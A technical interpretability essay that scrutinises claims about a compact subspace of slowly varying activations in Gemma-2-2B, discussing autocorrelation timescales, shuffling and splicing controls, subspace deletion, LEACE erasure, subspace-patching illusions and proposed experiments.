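Context can also vary slowly within a text and still go undetected if the same direction carries enough noise. Suppose a slow signal makes up a share f of a direction's variance, and the rest is noise that is independent from token to token. If the signal's own autocorrelation after k tokens is ρ(k), the direction's autocorrelation is

f × ρ(k)

With f = 0.1, this cannot exceed 0.1 however long the signal lasts, so any threshold above 0.1 gives a timescale of one token. The table shows the effect for a signal whose own autocorrelation takes 200 tokens to fall to 0.37.

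| Signal's share of the variance | Timescale of the direction, in tokens |
|---|---|
| 100% | 200 |
| 80% | 156 |
| 60% | 98 |
| 40% | 17 |
| 30% | 1 |
| 10% | 1 |

The signal lasts equally long in every row, so the timescale depends on both how long the slow part lasts and how much of a direction's variance is slow. In the experiment, the slowest tenth of the fitted directions had timescales of at least 17 tokens. A timescale of 17 tokens could mean a clean signal that fades within a sentence or two, or a signal that lasts for hundreds of tokens but accounts for only 40% of the variance.

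A transformer can still use a signal that accounts for 10% of a direction's variance. If the signal hardly changes over 100 tokens, an attention head that averages the direction's value over those tokens reduces the variance of the noise a hundredfold. The signal accounts for 92% of the variance of that average.

Averaging the autocorrelation over documents can hide slow directions in the same way. If a direction has an autocorrelation of 0.9 in a tenth of documents, perhaps only in legal texts, and zero in the rest, its average is 0.09 and its measured timescale is one token. This biases the measurement against the hypothesis that different kinds of text use different directions, because averaging hides the directions that would support it. The concern is realistic, since Lubana and colleagues found that correlations between activations depend on the context and that their statistics change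 markedly over a sequence.

### Why fast PCA axes do not rule out diffuse storage

In the experiment, the slowest tenth of both PCA axes and random directions had timescales starting at one token, compared with 17 tokens for the directions fitted to be slow. PCA axes would look fast even if much of the space were slow, so this contrast does not show that slow information is confined to a small part of the space.

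Scale N PCA axes so that each has a variance of 1, and call their values y_1, ..., y_N. PCA axes are uncorrelated at any single token, so the combination

s = (y_1 + y_2 + ... + y_N) / √N

also has a variance of 1. Suppose s is perfectly slow. Its covariance with each axis is 1/√N, so each axis can be written as

y_i = s/√N + r_i

where r_i is uncorrelated with s. The slow part of the axis has a variance of 1/N. If the remainders vary independently from token to token, the autocorrelation of every axis is 1/N.

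If a perfectly slow direction combines two PCA axes equally, each axis can have an autocorrelation of 0.5. With three axes the autocorrelation falls to 0.33, which is below the 0.37 threshold, so all three can have a timescale of one token. With 256 axes, the slow share of each is 0.4%.

The same reasoning applies when many directions are slow. A random direction's slow share is roughly the slow share of all the variance within documents. If 800 of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions were perfectly slow, and all dimensions had equal variance, a random direction would have a slow share of about 35%. Its timescale would still be one token, the same as with 31 slow dimensions.

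The distribution of timescales among the fitted directions is better evidence for compactness, because the fitting method searches for combinations in which slow variation dominates. If hundreds of perfectly slow directions existed, the method should have found many more than 31. However, it would miss hundreds of weak signals that each make up 10% of the variance in a separate direction, because no combination of them would be slow enough to pass the threshold.

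The count of 31 also depends on the counting method. The experimenter subtracted the median timescale of random directions from each direction's timescale, then counted how many directions account for about 80% of the total excess. Suppose the random median is one token, 20 directions have timescales of 101 tokens, and another 200 have timescales of three. The 20 slowest contribute 2,000 tokens of excess and the others 400, so the count would be 20, even though 220 directions vary more slowly than a typical random one.

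### What the shuffling control could show

When the experimenter also shuffled the token positions within each document, the timescale that marks off the slowest tenth fell from 17 tokens to one. The experimenter may have shuffled the tokens and run the model again, or run the model on normal text and then reordered the stored activations. The published description fits both procedures, since it states only that shuffling preserves the set of tokens and destroys sequential context.

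If the experimenter reordered stored activations, the slow variation was bound to disappear, because after a random reordering of T values, the expected correlation between values at any two positions is −1/(T − 1), or about −0.001 for 1,024 tokens. This is true whether the original sequence reflected context, position or anything else that varied smoothly. The control would confirm that the measure doesn't find long timescales in a random sequence, but it wouldn't show why the original sequence varied slowly.

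Running the model on shuffled words would be much more informative. Position effects should survive shuffling, since Song and Zhong found the same smooth, roughly ten-dimensional pattern when they gave BLOOM random tokens. Attention heads that average over many earlier tokens would also still produce slowly changing outputs. If the timescale of the variation dropped to one token, that would be evidence against both position effects and averaging as explanations.

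The drop is so complete that reordering seems more likely than a rerun, but a rerun could also have produced it. Shuffled text is very unlike the model's training text, and the directions were fitted to normal text, so the slow signals could have persisted in a rerun but fallen below the threshold.

Neither version supports the forum post's conclusion that the control rules out recurring clusters of tokens as the cause, because shuffling breaks up clusters along with everything else. Suppose a direction only detects whether the current token belongs to program code, and pages alternate between code and prose in stretches that last 34 tokens on average. If the chance of a switch is the same at every token, the direction has a timescale of 17 tokens, even though its value at each token contains no information from earlier ones. Shuffling the tokens would reduce this timescale to one. The forum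 post acknowledges elsewhere that such local clustering remains in the data, and proposes shuffling whole sentences and using paraphrases to reduce it.

### Splicing sentences from different documents

Luo and colleagues compared natural documents with text spliced together from different documents. This control keeps each sentence intact. One of their tests was on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer used in the slow-direction experiment.

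They also measured persistence differently. For an SAE feature whose direction is d, let p_t be the projection of the residual stream onto d at token t. The persistence after τ tokens is

R(τ) = (average of p_(t+τ) when the feature is active at t − overall average of p) / (average of p_t when the feature is active − overall average of p)

The overall average covers all documents, so a value that stays constant within each document but differs between documents counts fully as slow variation. For example, if p has one constant value in French texts and another in all others, R(τ) equals 1 at every distance. Subtracting each document's mean instead would leave no slow variation in the same direction.

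The much faster decline of R(τ) in spliced text is hard to attribute to position, because a smooth position effect should be similar in spliced and unspliced text. Words that cluster within a sentence can't explain it either, because splicing leaves sentences intact and changes only the continuity of the document. Splicing therefore gives better evidence than shuffling that the text's wider context affects later activations.

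Slow variation does not show that the model carries context forward, because a text about cosmology keeps using words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", and each can activate the same feature again. Splicing removes both this repetition and the continuity of subject, so the difference between natural and spliced text includes the effects of both.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether past feature activations help reconstruct later activations. They multiplied each feature's earlier activation by a fitted weight and added the result to a standard SAE's reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, activations from one token earlier removed about 0.40% of the reconstruction error, and activations from 16 tokens earlier removed about 0.02%. Activations from spliced text gave no improvement. The gains are small, but the test probably understates persistence, because a standard SAE already reconstructs much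 of the context present in the current activation, and the correction lets each past feature contribute only along its own direction.

### What survives the objections

These problems don't mean that the slow directions are a statistical accident. The experimenter fitted them on one set of documents and measured their timescales on others, with very similar results. The slowness also extends beyond a few carefully chosen axes. All 512 random combinations of the 31 directions had longer timescales than at least 95% of random directions in the full space. Random combinations of only the directions ranked 17 to 31, which leave out the 16 slowest, still had a median timescale of 14 tokens.

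The experiment identified a real subspace of about 31 dimensions in which slow variation within documents is strong relative to other variation. This could be useful for monitoring, because an observer can read a slowly changing value in these directions with relatively little interference from the current token.

The number of dimensions that carry context could be much larger than 31, because this count leaves out signals that stay constant throughout a document and slow signals in noisy directions. The number could also be smaller, because the count may include directions that reflect position or runs of similar words rather than information carried forward from earlier text.

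## Whether deleting a subspace shows where information was

To test whether the 31 slow directions account for nearly all the slow variation in the layer or only its most visible part, the experimenter deleted slow directions from the activations. Almost no slow variation remained, and the forum post presents this as evidence that the deleted directions carry essentially all the persistent structure. However, deleting a very different subspace had the same effect, and the experimenter didn't measure whether either deletion changed the model's predictions.

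### The deletion test

The experimenter split the training documents into groups of 3,200 and 800 and fitted directions to each group by the same method. The directions from the larger group defined the subspace to delete, and another 128 from the smaller group served as test directions. The experimenter then projected the subspace out of the activations in separate documents and measured the timescales of the test directions again.

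Before the deletion, the slowest tenth of the test directions had timescales of at least 19 or 20 tokens. Deleting the slow subspace almost eliminated these long timescales, and deleting the same number of top PCA axes had just as large an effect. Deleting 256 random directions had hardly any effect.

The deleted slow subspace seems to have had 256 dimensions, not 31. The random control used 256 directions, the PCA control was the same size as the slow subspace, and the forum post explains the PCA result in terms of the top 256 axes. The experimenter fitted only 256 candidate slow directions, so the deletion would have removed nearly all of them, including more than 200 outside the group of 31. So the result doesn't show that deleting 31 directions is enough.

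### What the test directions can detect

With the deleted subspace spanned by the columns of U, the value along a test direction u after the deletion is

u · (x − UUᵀx) = (u − UUᵀu) · x

The right-hand side is the dot product of the original activation with the part of u that lies outside the deleted subspace. The test therefore measures timescales along only the remaining part of each test direction. The deleted and test directions come from applying the same method to similar documents, so the test directions probably lie largely in the deleted subspace. The remaining parts would then consist mostly of small, nearly random differences between the two fits.

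Such leftovers would look fast even if much of the remaining space were slow, just as a random direction had a timescale of one token in the earlier example with 800 slow dimensions. Hundreds of slow dimensions probably did not remain, because the fitting method should have found them before the faster directions it returned. But if they had remained, test directions fitted before the deletion could not have revealed them.

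A better test would be to delete only the 31 slow directions, run the fitting method again on the resulting activations, and see how slow the new directions are. If even the slowest new direction had a timescale of about one token, the original 31 would contain all the slow variation that the method can detect. If the method instead found another 50 directions with timescales of 15 tokens, the original 31 would contain only part of that variation.

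The existing test is still a useful check on reproducibility. If the two groups of documents had produced unrelated slow directions, deleting one group's directions would have left the other's largely intact.

### Why deleting PCA axes works as well

The PCA result puzzled the experimenter because only about 52% of the squared length of the 31-dimensional slow basis lies within the top 256 PCA axes. If deleting those axes leaves about half of each slow direction, one might expect about half of its slow signal to remain. The forum post concludes that slowness depends on how many high-variance axes vary together.

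A short calculation suggests a simpler explanation. A direction's length doesn't determine how much each part contributes to its signal, because activations vary much more along some axes than along others. Suppose that half of a slow direction's squared length lies within the top 256 axes, and that activations vary 50 times less along the rest of it. The part outside then supplies

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 2%

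of the signal's variance. The factor of 50 is an assumption, but the top PCA axes have more variance than the others by definition.

A weak signal can still be slow, since autocorrelation doesn't depend on scale. But the outside part's small share of the full signal's variance limits how much of the outside part is slow. PCA axes are uncorrelated at any single token, so this share equals the squared correlation between the outside part and the full signal. If the full signal has an autocorrelation of 1 and the rest of the outside part changes independently from token to token, the share is also the outside part's autocorrelation.

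| Variance along the inside part, relative to the outside part | Share of the signal from outside | Timescale of the outside part, threshold 1/e |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Long |
| 2 times as large | 33% | One token |
| 10 times as large | 9% | One token |
| 50 times as large | 2% | One token |

A ratio of about 1.7 is already enough to reduce the timescale to one token, so the PCA result would be expected even if slow variation had no special connection to the PCA axes.

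This also makes the random control less informative. Deleting 256 random directions removes about 11% of the variance on average, while deleting the top 256 PCA axes removes the most variance possible for 256 directions. A better control would delete fast directions that together have as much variance as the slow subspace.

### Three claims about the same information

People who say a subspace contains some information may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a probe can read the information there, that no linear probe can read it anywhere in the layer after the subspace is deleted, or that the model's behaviour depends on it.

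The deletion test doesn't establish any of them for a particular kind of context. The experimenter didn't train probes to predict labels such as language or topic. The experimenter also changed only recorded activations, so later layers never received the altered vectors.

Even a behavioural test would leave some doubt about where the model stored the information. In the lookback experiments, Llama-3-70B used a small code at the final token to determine which drink to fetch from earlier in the story. Deleting that code would prevent the model from naming the drink, although the drink was stored elsewhere. Conversely, deleting a subspace that did hold the information might do little damage, because later layers can work it out again. For example, a model that loses a separate signal for the language can still recognize French from the words.

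Deletion can also do damage unrelated to context. The 31-dimensional slow subspace contains the first PCA axis, so deleting the subspace removes the direction along which activations vary most.

### What linear erasure requires

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for making an attribute unreadable to linear probes. If the mean activation is the same for every value of the attribute, no linear probe can beat a constant guess on cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Otherwise, some linear probe can do better.

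A linear map makes the means for all values of an attribute equal only if it removes the difference between each value's mean and the overall mean. An attribute with k values has k such differences, but they sum to zero when weighted by how common each value is, so at most k − 1 are independent. Deleting k − 1 dimensions is therefore always enough to make the means equal.

| Attribute | Dimensions to delete, at most |
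|---|---|
| Formal or informal | 1 |
| Five subjects | 4 |
| 32 languages | 31 |
| 1,000 topics | 999 |

The number of dimensions to delete can be much smaller if the means vary mostly along a few dimensions. The 150 character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku could require 149 dimensions, but six contained 95% of the variance among their means. The size of the subspace to delete therefore depends on how the model arranges the values as well as how many there are.

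The condition also exposes a problem with deleting the slow directions themselves. The best direction for reading a signal can differ from the direction in which the model adds it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates,

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n

where s is a slow signal and n is fast noise, both with a variance of 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ gives s exactly, so a method that looks for slow directions would choose (1, −1). Projecting out this direction leaves n + s/2 in both coordinates. Only 20% of its variance is slow, so its timescale is one token. But averaging it over 100 tokens, during which s barely changes, leaves a signal that is 96% slow. The deletion has hidden the slow signal from the timescale measure without removing it.

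The *LEACE* method avoids this problem. It rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the directions related to the attribute, and then undoes the rescaling. In this example, it reads s along (1, −1) but subtracts it along (1, 0), the direction in which the model added it. This leaves only n in both coordinates. Among all methods that meet the condition with a linear map plus a constant, LEACE also changes the activations least on average.

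Even after exact linear erasure, a nonlinear probe may still be able to read the attribute. A linear classifier may also still be accurate, because equal class means don't rule that out. Suppose the value along a direction is 0 in every informal text, while in formal texts it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of texts correctly if the two kinds are equally common. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about measures of ranking.

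Erasing an attribute across a whole collection of texts may also leave it readable within each kind of text, a distinction *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also draws. This matters for the hypothesis that the directions change from one kind of text to another. Suppose a model encodes formality along a different direction in each of 200 equally common kinds of text, and these directions are all perpendicular to one another. Over the whole collection, the means for formal and informal texts differ only along the average of these directions. Deleting that average direction makes the overall means equal, but it removes only 1/200 of the squared distance between formal and informal examples within each kind of text. A probe trained on contracts alone would therefore work almost as well as before. An experimenter who tested only one probe on the mixed collection would wrongly conclude that formality had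 occupied a single dimension.

### The calendar study

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, compared what a probe can decode with what affects a model's answers. They asked Gemma-2-2B questions such as how many days are between March 15th and June 22nd. The model answered 42% of the test questions correctly without intervention. A linear probe on layer 1 predicted the day of the year with an R² of 0.98.

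Deleting the probe's directions reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The researchers then searched the same layer for the four-dimensional subspace whose deletion would do the most damage. Deleting the one they found reduced accuracy to zero. The table compares this subspace with other four-dimensional subspaces.

| Subspace deleted | Loss of accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.04 |
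| Probe for the day of the year | 0.6 |
| Subspace found by LEACE | None |
| Directions to which the answer is most sensitive | 5 |
| Top four PCA axes | 18.5 |
| Subspace found by the search | 42 |

The probe result is good evidence that a probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. In the open model Pythia-1.4B, a probe for the day of the year reached an R² of 0.956 before training, when the model couldn't have learned anything about calendars. But later layers may also have recovered the date from other information about the words "March" and "15th", which would help explain why deleting the probe's directions did little damage.

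Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the model calculates durations in the searched subspace. They have some evidence that deleting it affects durations specifically. After the deletion, accuracy on 160 simple arithmetic and counting questions stayed at 100%, and accuracy on 80 questions about removing items from a group fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. Five searches from different starting points also found similar four-dimensional subspaces.

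Other details suggest that the deletion did more than remove information about dates. Afterward, the model no longer began its answers with a number. Its loss on the correct answer rose by 69 (in natural-log units), whereas guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a loss of only about 12.5. A model that only lacked the dates should be uncertain, not confidently wrong. SAE features aligned with the subspace at layer 1 respond to forms of the verb "to be". The subspace may therefore help the model recognize that the question calls for a number. If so, deleting it would make the answer wrong even if the dates and the calculation were elsewhere.

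The deletions also differed in size. The searched subspace contained 19% of the length of a typical activation, compared with 3% for the probe's directions and 4% for random ones. In squared length, deleting the searched subspace removed about 22 times as much as a random deletion, so the random control doesn't show what an equally large but irrelevant change would do. The top PCA axes are a better comparison for size, and deleting them caused almost half as much damage as deleting the searched subspace.

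The angle between the two subspaces adds little to these results, because almost any two small subspaces of a 2,304-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, even when the model uses both. The searched subspace was at about 88° to the probe's, which the researchers emphasize because it matches the average for random subspaces.

The experimenter chose the slow directions, like the probe, for what an observer can measure and not for their effect on predictions. The calendar study shows why it would be a mistake to assume they have such an effect.

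### How subspace patching can mislead

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with deletion by replacing values instead of removing them. In activation patching, they run a model on one input and copy an activation from that run into a run on another input. In subspace patching, they copy only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. Along a unit direction v, the new activation is

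x_new = x_B + (v · x_A − v · x_B) v

where x_A comes from the first run and x_B from the second. If the output changes to match the first input, it is tempting to conclude that v carries the relevant information.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this conclusion can be wrong. They describe a small network that turns a number x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), then calculates its output as

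y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x. The first hidden value, h₁, contains x but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, is always zero, although it would affect the output if it changed. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose an experimenter patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly the intended result. The patch leaves h₃ unchanged and uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, a pathway that is normally dormant.

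They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the model should predict "Mary". They patched between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. At 100% the model has no preference, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

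| What the researchers replaced at the last token | Preference removed |
|---|---|
| All hidden values of the feed-forward block in layer 8 | −8% |
| One learned direction among them | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the block's output | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One learned direction in that residual stream | 140.7% |

Replacing the whole feed-forward activation slightly strengthened the correct preference, but replacing one direction in it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the output by itself. That part supplied the difference between the two sentences, and the rest of the direction turned that difference into a change in the output.

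Makelov and colleagues argue that subspaces of the residual stream are less prone to this illusion than subspaces of feed-forward activations. At least three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2's feed-forward activations have no effect on the block's output, so a search there can draw on many inactive directions. They also checked the direction learned in the residual stream against earlier findings about the circuit, and concluded that this direction does represent the order of the names.

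Wu and colleagues disputed the dormant-pathway interpretation in 2024. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "dormant" depends on the choice of axes, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge for their small network. The table shows the same patch, from 1 to 5, along three perpendicular directions.

| Direction patched | Change in output |
|---|---|
| h₃ | +4 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | +4 |
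| Halfway between h₁ and −h₂ | −4 |
| All three together | +4 |

With these axes, the supposedly misleading direction always carries a signal, which another direction cancels. Both descriptions fit the same network. Under either one, replacing the misleading direction alone produces an effect that doesn't occur when the whole activation changes.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this observation into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of replacing perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of replacing all of it. So if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposite effect. In GPT-2's residual stream, replacing the learned direction had an effect of 140.7%, and replacing the whole activation had an effect of 123.6%. If the rule held exactly, the remaining directions would contribute about −17%.

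A learned direction may have such a large effect because researchers train it to. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Makelov and colleagues used, adjusts a subspace by gradient descent until patching it produces the desired output. The usual training objective always gives a better score to a stronger push towards the desired answer. On a film review task, a direction found this way in the small open model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole input did.

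Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of exceeding it. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess at the last step before the output. The result was similar inside the network, where ordinary DAS had exceeded the effect of whole-activation patching at most locations. Residual-stream subspaces may therefore be less prone to the illusion in feed-forward blocks, but a search can still exaggerate their effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite a 2026 study by Grant and colleagues, who found that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways.

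The calendar search, which deleted a subspace instead of patching it, has a similar weakness because its objective rewarded larger effects without limit. Deletion has no upper reference as natural as the one for patching, because deleting an entire activation destroys far more than the information in question.

The slow subspace has an advantage here because it was fitted using only the activations, not the effects of interventions on the output. The fitting therefore couldn't select directions for their exaggerated effects. Replacing the slow part of one text's activations with that of another text could still have a larger effect than replacing the activations entirely.

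## Experiments that would tell the hypotheses apart

Most of the tests that could settle the dispute exist in some form, but researchers have run them on different models and different kinds of information. A decisive study would run them all on the same layers of the same models, using texts whose persistent content is known in advance.

### Texts with known content

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) used artificial texts of this kind in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. In their data, one hidden symbol produces two others, each of these produces two more, and the fifth level gives a sequence of 32 tokens. A symbol near the top therefore influences a long stretch of tokens, while one near the bottom influences only a pair. They trained a small transformer on these sequences and used regression to find how its activations encode each symbol. In layer 4, the encoded symbols accounted for 55–95% of the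 activations' autocorrelation, and each symbol's contribution disappeared where its stretch of tokens ended, so slow variation in this model came largely from stored context.

Nobody seems to have built an equivalent collection in natural language. Each document would have to contain document constants (such as its subject and format), updated variables (such as a running count) and exact details (such as an account number) that are needed later in only some documents. Researchers should choose these properties independently, because if every legal text were also formal, one direction could predict both, and the context would look more compact than it is.

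Each document should also contain the same neutral passage, such as a 100-token table of numbers, at the same position. Any difference between documents in the passage's activations must then come from earlier text. This prevents information about the topic from seeming to persist only because topic words are repeated.

Texts with a labelled running quantity would also show what kind of information a slow direction carries. The forum post's author distinguishes held state, a value that stays level through a passage, from a live variable, which changes as the text proceeds. The proposed test is to regress the value along each slow direction on the labelled quantity. For document i and token t, this could take the form

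p_it = α_i + β v_it + γ t + error

where p_it is the value along the direction, v_it is the labelled quantity and α_i is a separate level for each document. A direction carries held state if α_i differs widely between documents and β is near zero. It carries a live variable if β is large. The term γt is an addition to the original proposal. Without it, a direction that merely drifts with position would seem to track any count that rises through the text.

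Testing only the slow directions would miss some live variables. For example, a count that rises steadily over a 20-token line and then resets has an autocorrelation of 1 − 6(k/20)(1 − k/20) at a lag of k tokens, which is already below 1/e at k = 3. Researchers should therefore also test directions fitted to the labelled quantity itself.

### The recovery curve

A recovery curve would measure how compactly a layer holds its context. Let R²(k) be the share of the variance in the labelled properties that a linear regression can explain from the best k dimensions of the activation, averaged over all the properties. For an activation with d dimensions, the recovery curve is

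C(k) = R²(k) / R²(d)

If C(31) = 0.9, 31 dimensions contain 90% of the labelled context that a linear probe can read from the layer. To find the best dimensions, researchers can fit one regression from the whole activation to all the labels and apply PCA to its predictions. The first k axes of the predictions correspond to k directions in the activation. They would then calculate C(k) on held-out documents and compare it with the curve for an untrained network.

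The number of labels limits what the curve can show, because a regression onto ten labels can identify at most ten dimensions. A fair test of the 31-dimensional claim therefore needs hundreds of labels. A variable with a curved encoding needs a separate label for each value. If the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku were a single numerical label, the regression would identify only one dimension, although the model encodes the count in about six.

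The exam-question test by Luo and colleagues gives a partial version of the curve, but it covers only five subjects, so it can't detect more than a handful of dimensions. The forum post also has a curve over dimensions, but it measures timescale rather than how much context each dimension adds. Random combinations of the two slowest directions had a median timescale of 298 tokens, compared with 116 for the five slowest and 25 for all 31, so slowness falls off steeply within the subspace.

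An invented example shows why the two kinds of curve can lead to different conclusions. Models A and B have 2,304-dimensional activations, and researchers have labelled 310 independent properties of the texts. Both models encode the same 31 slowly drifting properties, each along its own direction. Model B also encodes the other 279, which stay constant throughout a document, each along a further direction of its own. Model A stores those 279 only at earlier tokens. Every encoded property accounts for 80% of the variance along its direction, and all other variance is noise that changes at each token.

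Subtracting each document's mean removes the constants, so both models have 31 slow directions and a timescale of one token in every other direction. Timescales therefore don't distinguish the models, but their recovery curves are very different.

| Dimensions (k) | Context recovered, model A | Context recovered, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 3% |
| 31 | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 100% | 32% |
| 310 | 100% | 100% |

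Researchers should report R²(d) along with the curve. Averaged over all 310 labels, R²(d) is 0.08 for model A and 0.8 for model B. A steep curve with a low maximum, like model A's, would mean that the current token's vector holds a small summary and that most of the context is elsewhere.

### Finding subspaces without labels

The recovery curve covers only properties that researchers think to label. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbour distance minimization, a method for finding candidate subspaces without labels or timescales. The method assumes that features fall into groups, where features in the same group exclude one another but features from different groups can occur together. For example, a sentence whose subject is "Alice" cannot also have "Bob" as its subject. A model can then let the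 features of one group overlap in a shared subspace, but overlap between groups would cause errors, so different groups should have perpendicular subspaces.

If a subspace matches one group, the activations projected onto it lie along a few lines, and most have a close neighbour. The projections are farther apart if the subspace mixes parts of several groups. The method therefore looks for the rotation of the activation space that minimizes the average distance from each projection to its nearest neighbour. It starts with 32-dimensional subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information is too high for their size.

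In layer 4 of GPT-2 Small, the method found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Huang and Hahn then ran five tests based on known circuits, in which they replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with its contents from another prompt. They summarized the results with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all the effect. They also calculated the coefficient using the effect per dimension and per unit of variance, to keep large or high-variance subspaces from dominating.

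| Source of the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| PCA axes (two arrangements) | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

In the test on comparing years, replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points. None of the other 12 subspaces lowered it by more than about 5 points, and the one with the highest variance had almost no effect. However, the average of 0.71 comes from the best of 24 settings, which the researchers compared on these same tests. The worst setting averaged 0.52, still well above PCA.

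Researchers could apply this method to layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and measure how the 31 slow directions are distributed over the resulting subspaces. By chance, a 64-dimensional subspace would contain about 3% of their squared length. If one or two subspaces contained most of it, that would confirm, using a method that ignores time, that the slow directions belong together. If the slow directions were spread evenly, they would more likely combine small parts of many variables. The method cannot confirm the number 31, because it never divides the space into pieces smaller than 32 dimensions.

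### What each hypothesis predicts

The table gives predictions for the recovery curve and three other tests. The transfer test fits a subspace to web pages and measures how much context it captures in computer code. The refitting test deletes the best 31 directions for web pages and searches the remaining activations for more directions. The last test blocks attention to the tokens where the information first appeared, after the model could have summarized it in later tokens.

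| Hypothesis | Recovery curve | Transfer to code | Refitting after deletion | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few fixed directions | Almost flat after a few dozen dimensions | Captures most of the context | Finds little more | Little damage |
| Many fixed directions | Rises over hundreds of dimensions | Captures a small share, as on web pages | Finds many more directions | Little damage |
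| Directions that change with the kind of text | Steep for each kind, gradual for all kinds together | Captures little | Finds little more on web pages but much on code | Little damage |
| Context stays at earlier tokens | Low maximum until the model needs the information | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Severe damage |

No single column separates all four hypotheses, but the columns together do. A mixture is also possible. If a model keeps a small summary and fetches details as needed, blocking attention should damage predictions that need an exact detail but barely affect those that depend on the subject.

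The forum post predicts that most models have a slow subspace whose orientation depends on the corpus. The transfer test would show how strong that dependence is. If the subspace for code is almost perpendicular to the one for web pages, the slow directions change with the kind of text, even though the subspace has few dimensions for each corpus.

Directions might also change from token to token. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that their autocorrelation counts only information that keeps the same direction at both tokens. It equals the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix

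M(τ) = E[x_(t−τ) x_tᵀ]

where x is the activation after subtracting its overall average. Suppose a model writes a property along the first axis at one token and along the second axis τ tokens later. The property then appears only off the diagonal of M(τ), so it adds nothing to the trace, even though both vectors contain it. They propose comparing the trace with measures of the full matrix, to find how much of a layer's persistence lies in fixed directions. Nobody appears to have done this yet.

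### Exchanging the contents of a subspace

An exchange test would show whether the model uses the information in a subspace. Researchers would run the model on two documents that differ in one persistent property, such as a cookery text and a legal text, each followed by the same neutral passage. At every token of the passage, they would patch the subspace from the donor into the recipient:

x_new = x_recipient + UUᵀ(x_donor − x_recipient)

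As before, the columns of U span the subspace. The model would then continue from the altered activations, and the researchers would measure whether its later predictions suit the donor or the recipient. Let D be the log-probability of a continuation that suits the donor minus that of one that suits the recipient. The share of the possible effect is

(D after exchanging the subspace − D before) / (D after exchanging the whole activation − D before)

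If storage is compact, exchanging the small subspace should give a share close to 1, and exchanging everything outside it should give a share close to 0. Testing both guards against the exaggerated effects that subspace patching can produce.

Huang and Hahn ran a related exchange in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Their prompts stated something false, for example that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeated the sentence without its last word. The model could complete the repeated sentence with "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from its training. One kind of donor prompt replaced both mentions of the name with an invented one, so the model had no stored knowledge of the person to use. The other replaced only the first mention, so the false statement was about a different person.

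In Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1,536 dimensions, exchanging one 256-dimensional subspace with the first kind of donor made the model always follow the prompt. The same exchange with the second kind left its answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of information from the prompt. Some subspaces in Gemma-2-2B also had a strong effect with one kind of donor and almost none with the other. The exchange can separate two sources of information within one layer, but the prompts were far too short to test persistence over hundreds of tokens.

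Luo and colleagues tested longer distances by adding to activations instead of exchanging them. They showed Gemma-2-2B a transcript, asked whether it contained a malicious instruction, and pushed the activation at the last token of the question along various directions by 10% of its length. Directions built from slow features shifted the answer most consistently, even 350 tokens after the untrusted text. This shows that the answer is sensitive to those directions, but not that the model used them to store the information. Exchanging activations would come closer to testing storage because it uses values that real documents produce.

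Later layers may restore what an exchange removes, because attention can still read the recipient's earlier tokens. Huang and Hahn avoided this in GPT-2 by choosing layers after all the relevant heads had written a piece of information and before any head had used it. They warn that an exchange one layer earlier could have had a negligible effect even in the right subspace, because a later head might have overwritten it. Many heads in many layers probably contribute to a property such as the subject of a text, so there may be no layer where all of them have written and no head has yet used the result.

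Researchers could instead run each exchange twice, once with normal attention and once with tokens from the neutral passage onwards prevented from attending to the recipient's earlier text. If predictions follow the donor only in the blocked run, the model uses the subspace but can also restore its original contents from earlier tokens. If predictions follow the recipient in both runs, the relevant information is probably outside the subspace.

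### Deleting the subspace and comparing predictions

Deletion tests should measure the model's predictions and distinguish damage to context from general damage. Researchers could first run the model on each text twice, once with the whole text available and once with only the last 20 tokens before each prediction. This would separate predictions that depend on distant context, which are much worse in the second run, from local ones, which hardly change. The researchers would then delete the subspace in one layer, run the remaining layers, and compare the increase in loss for the two groups.

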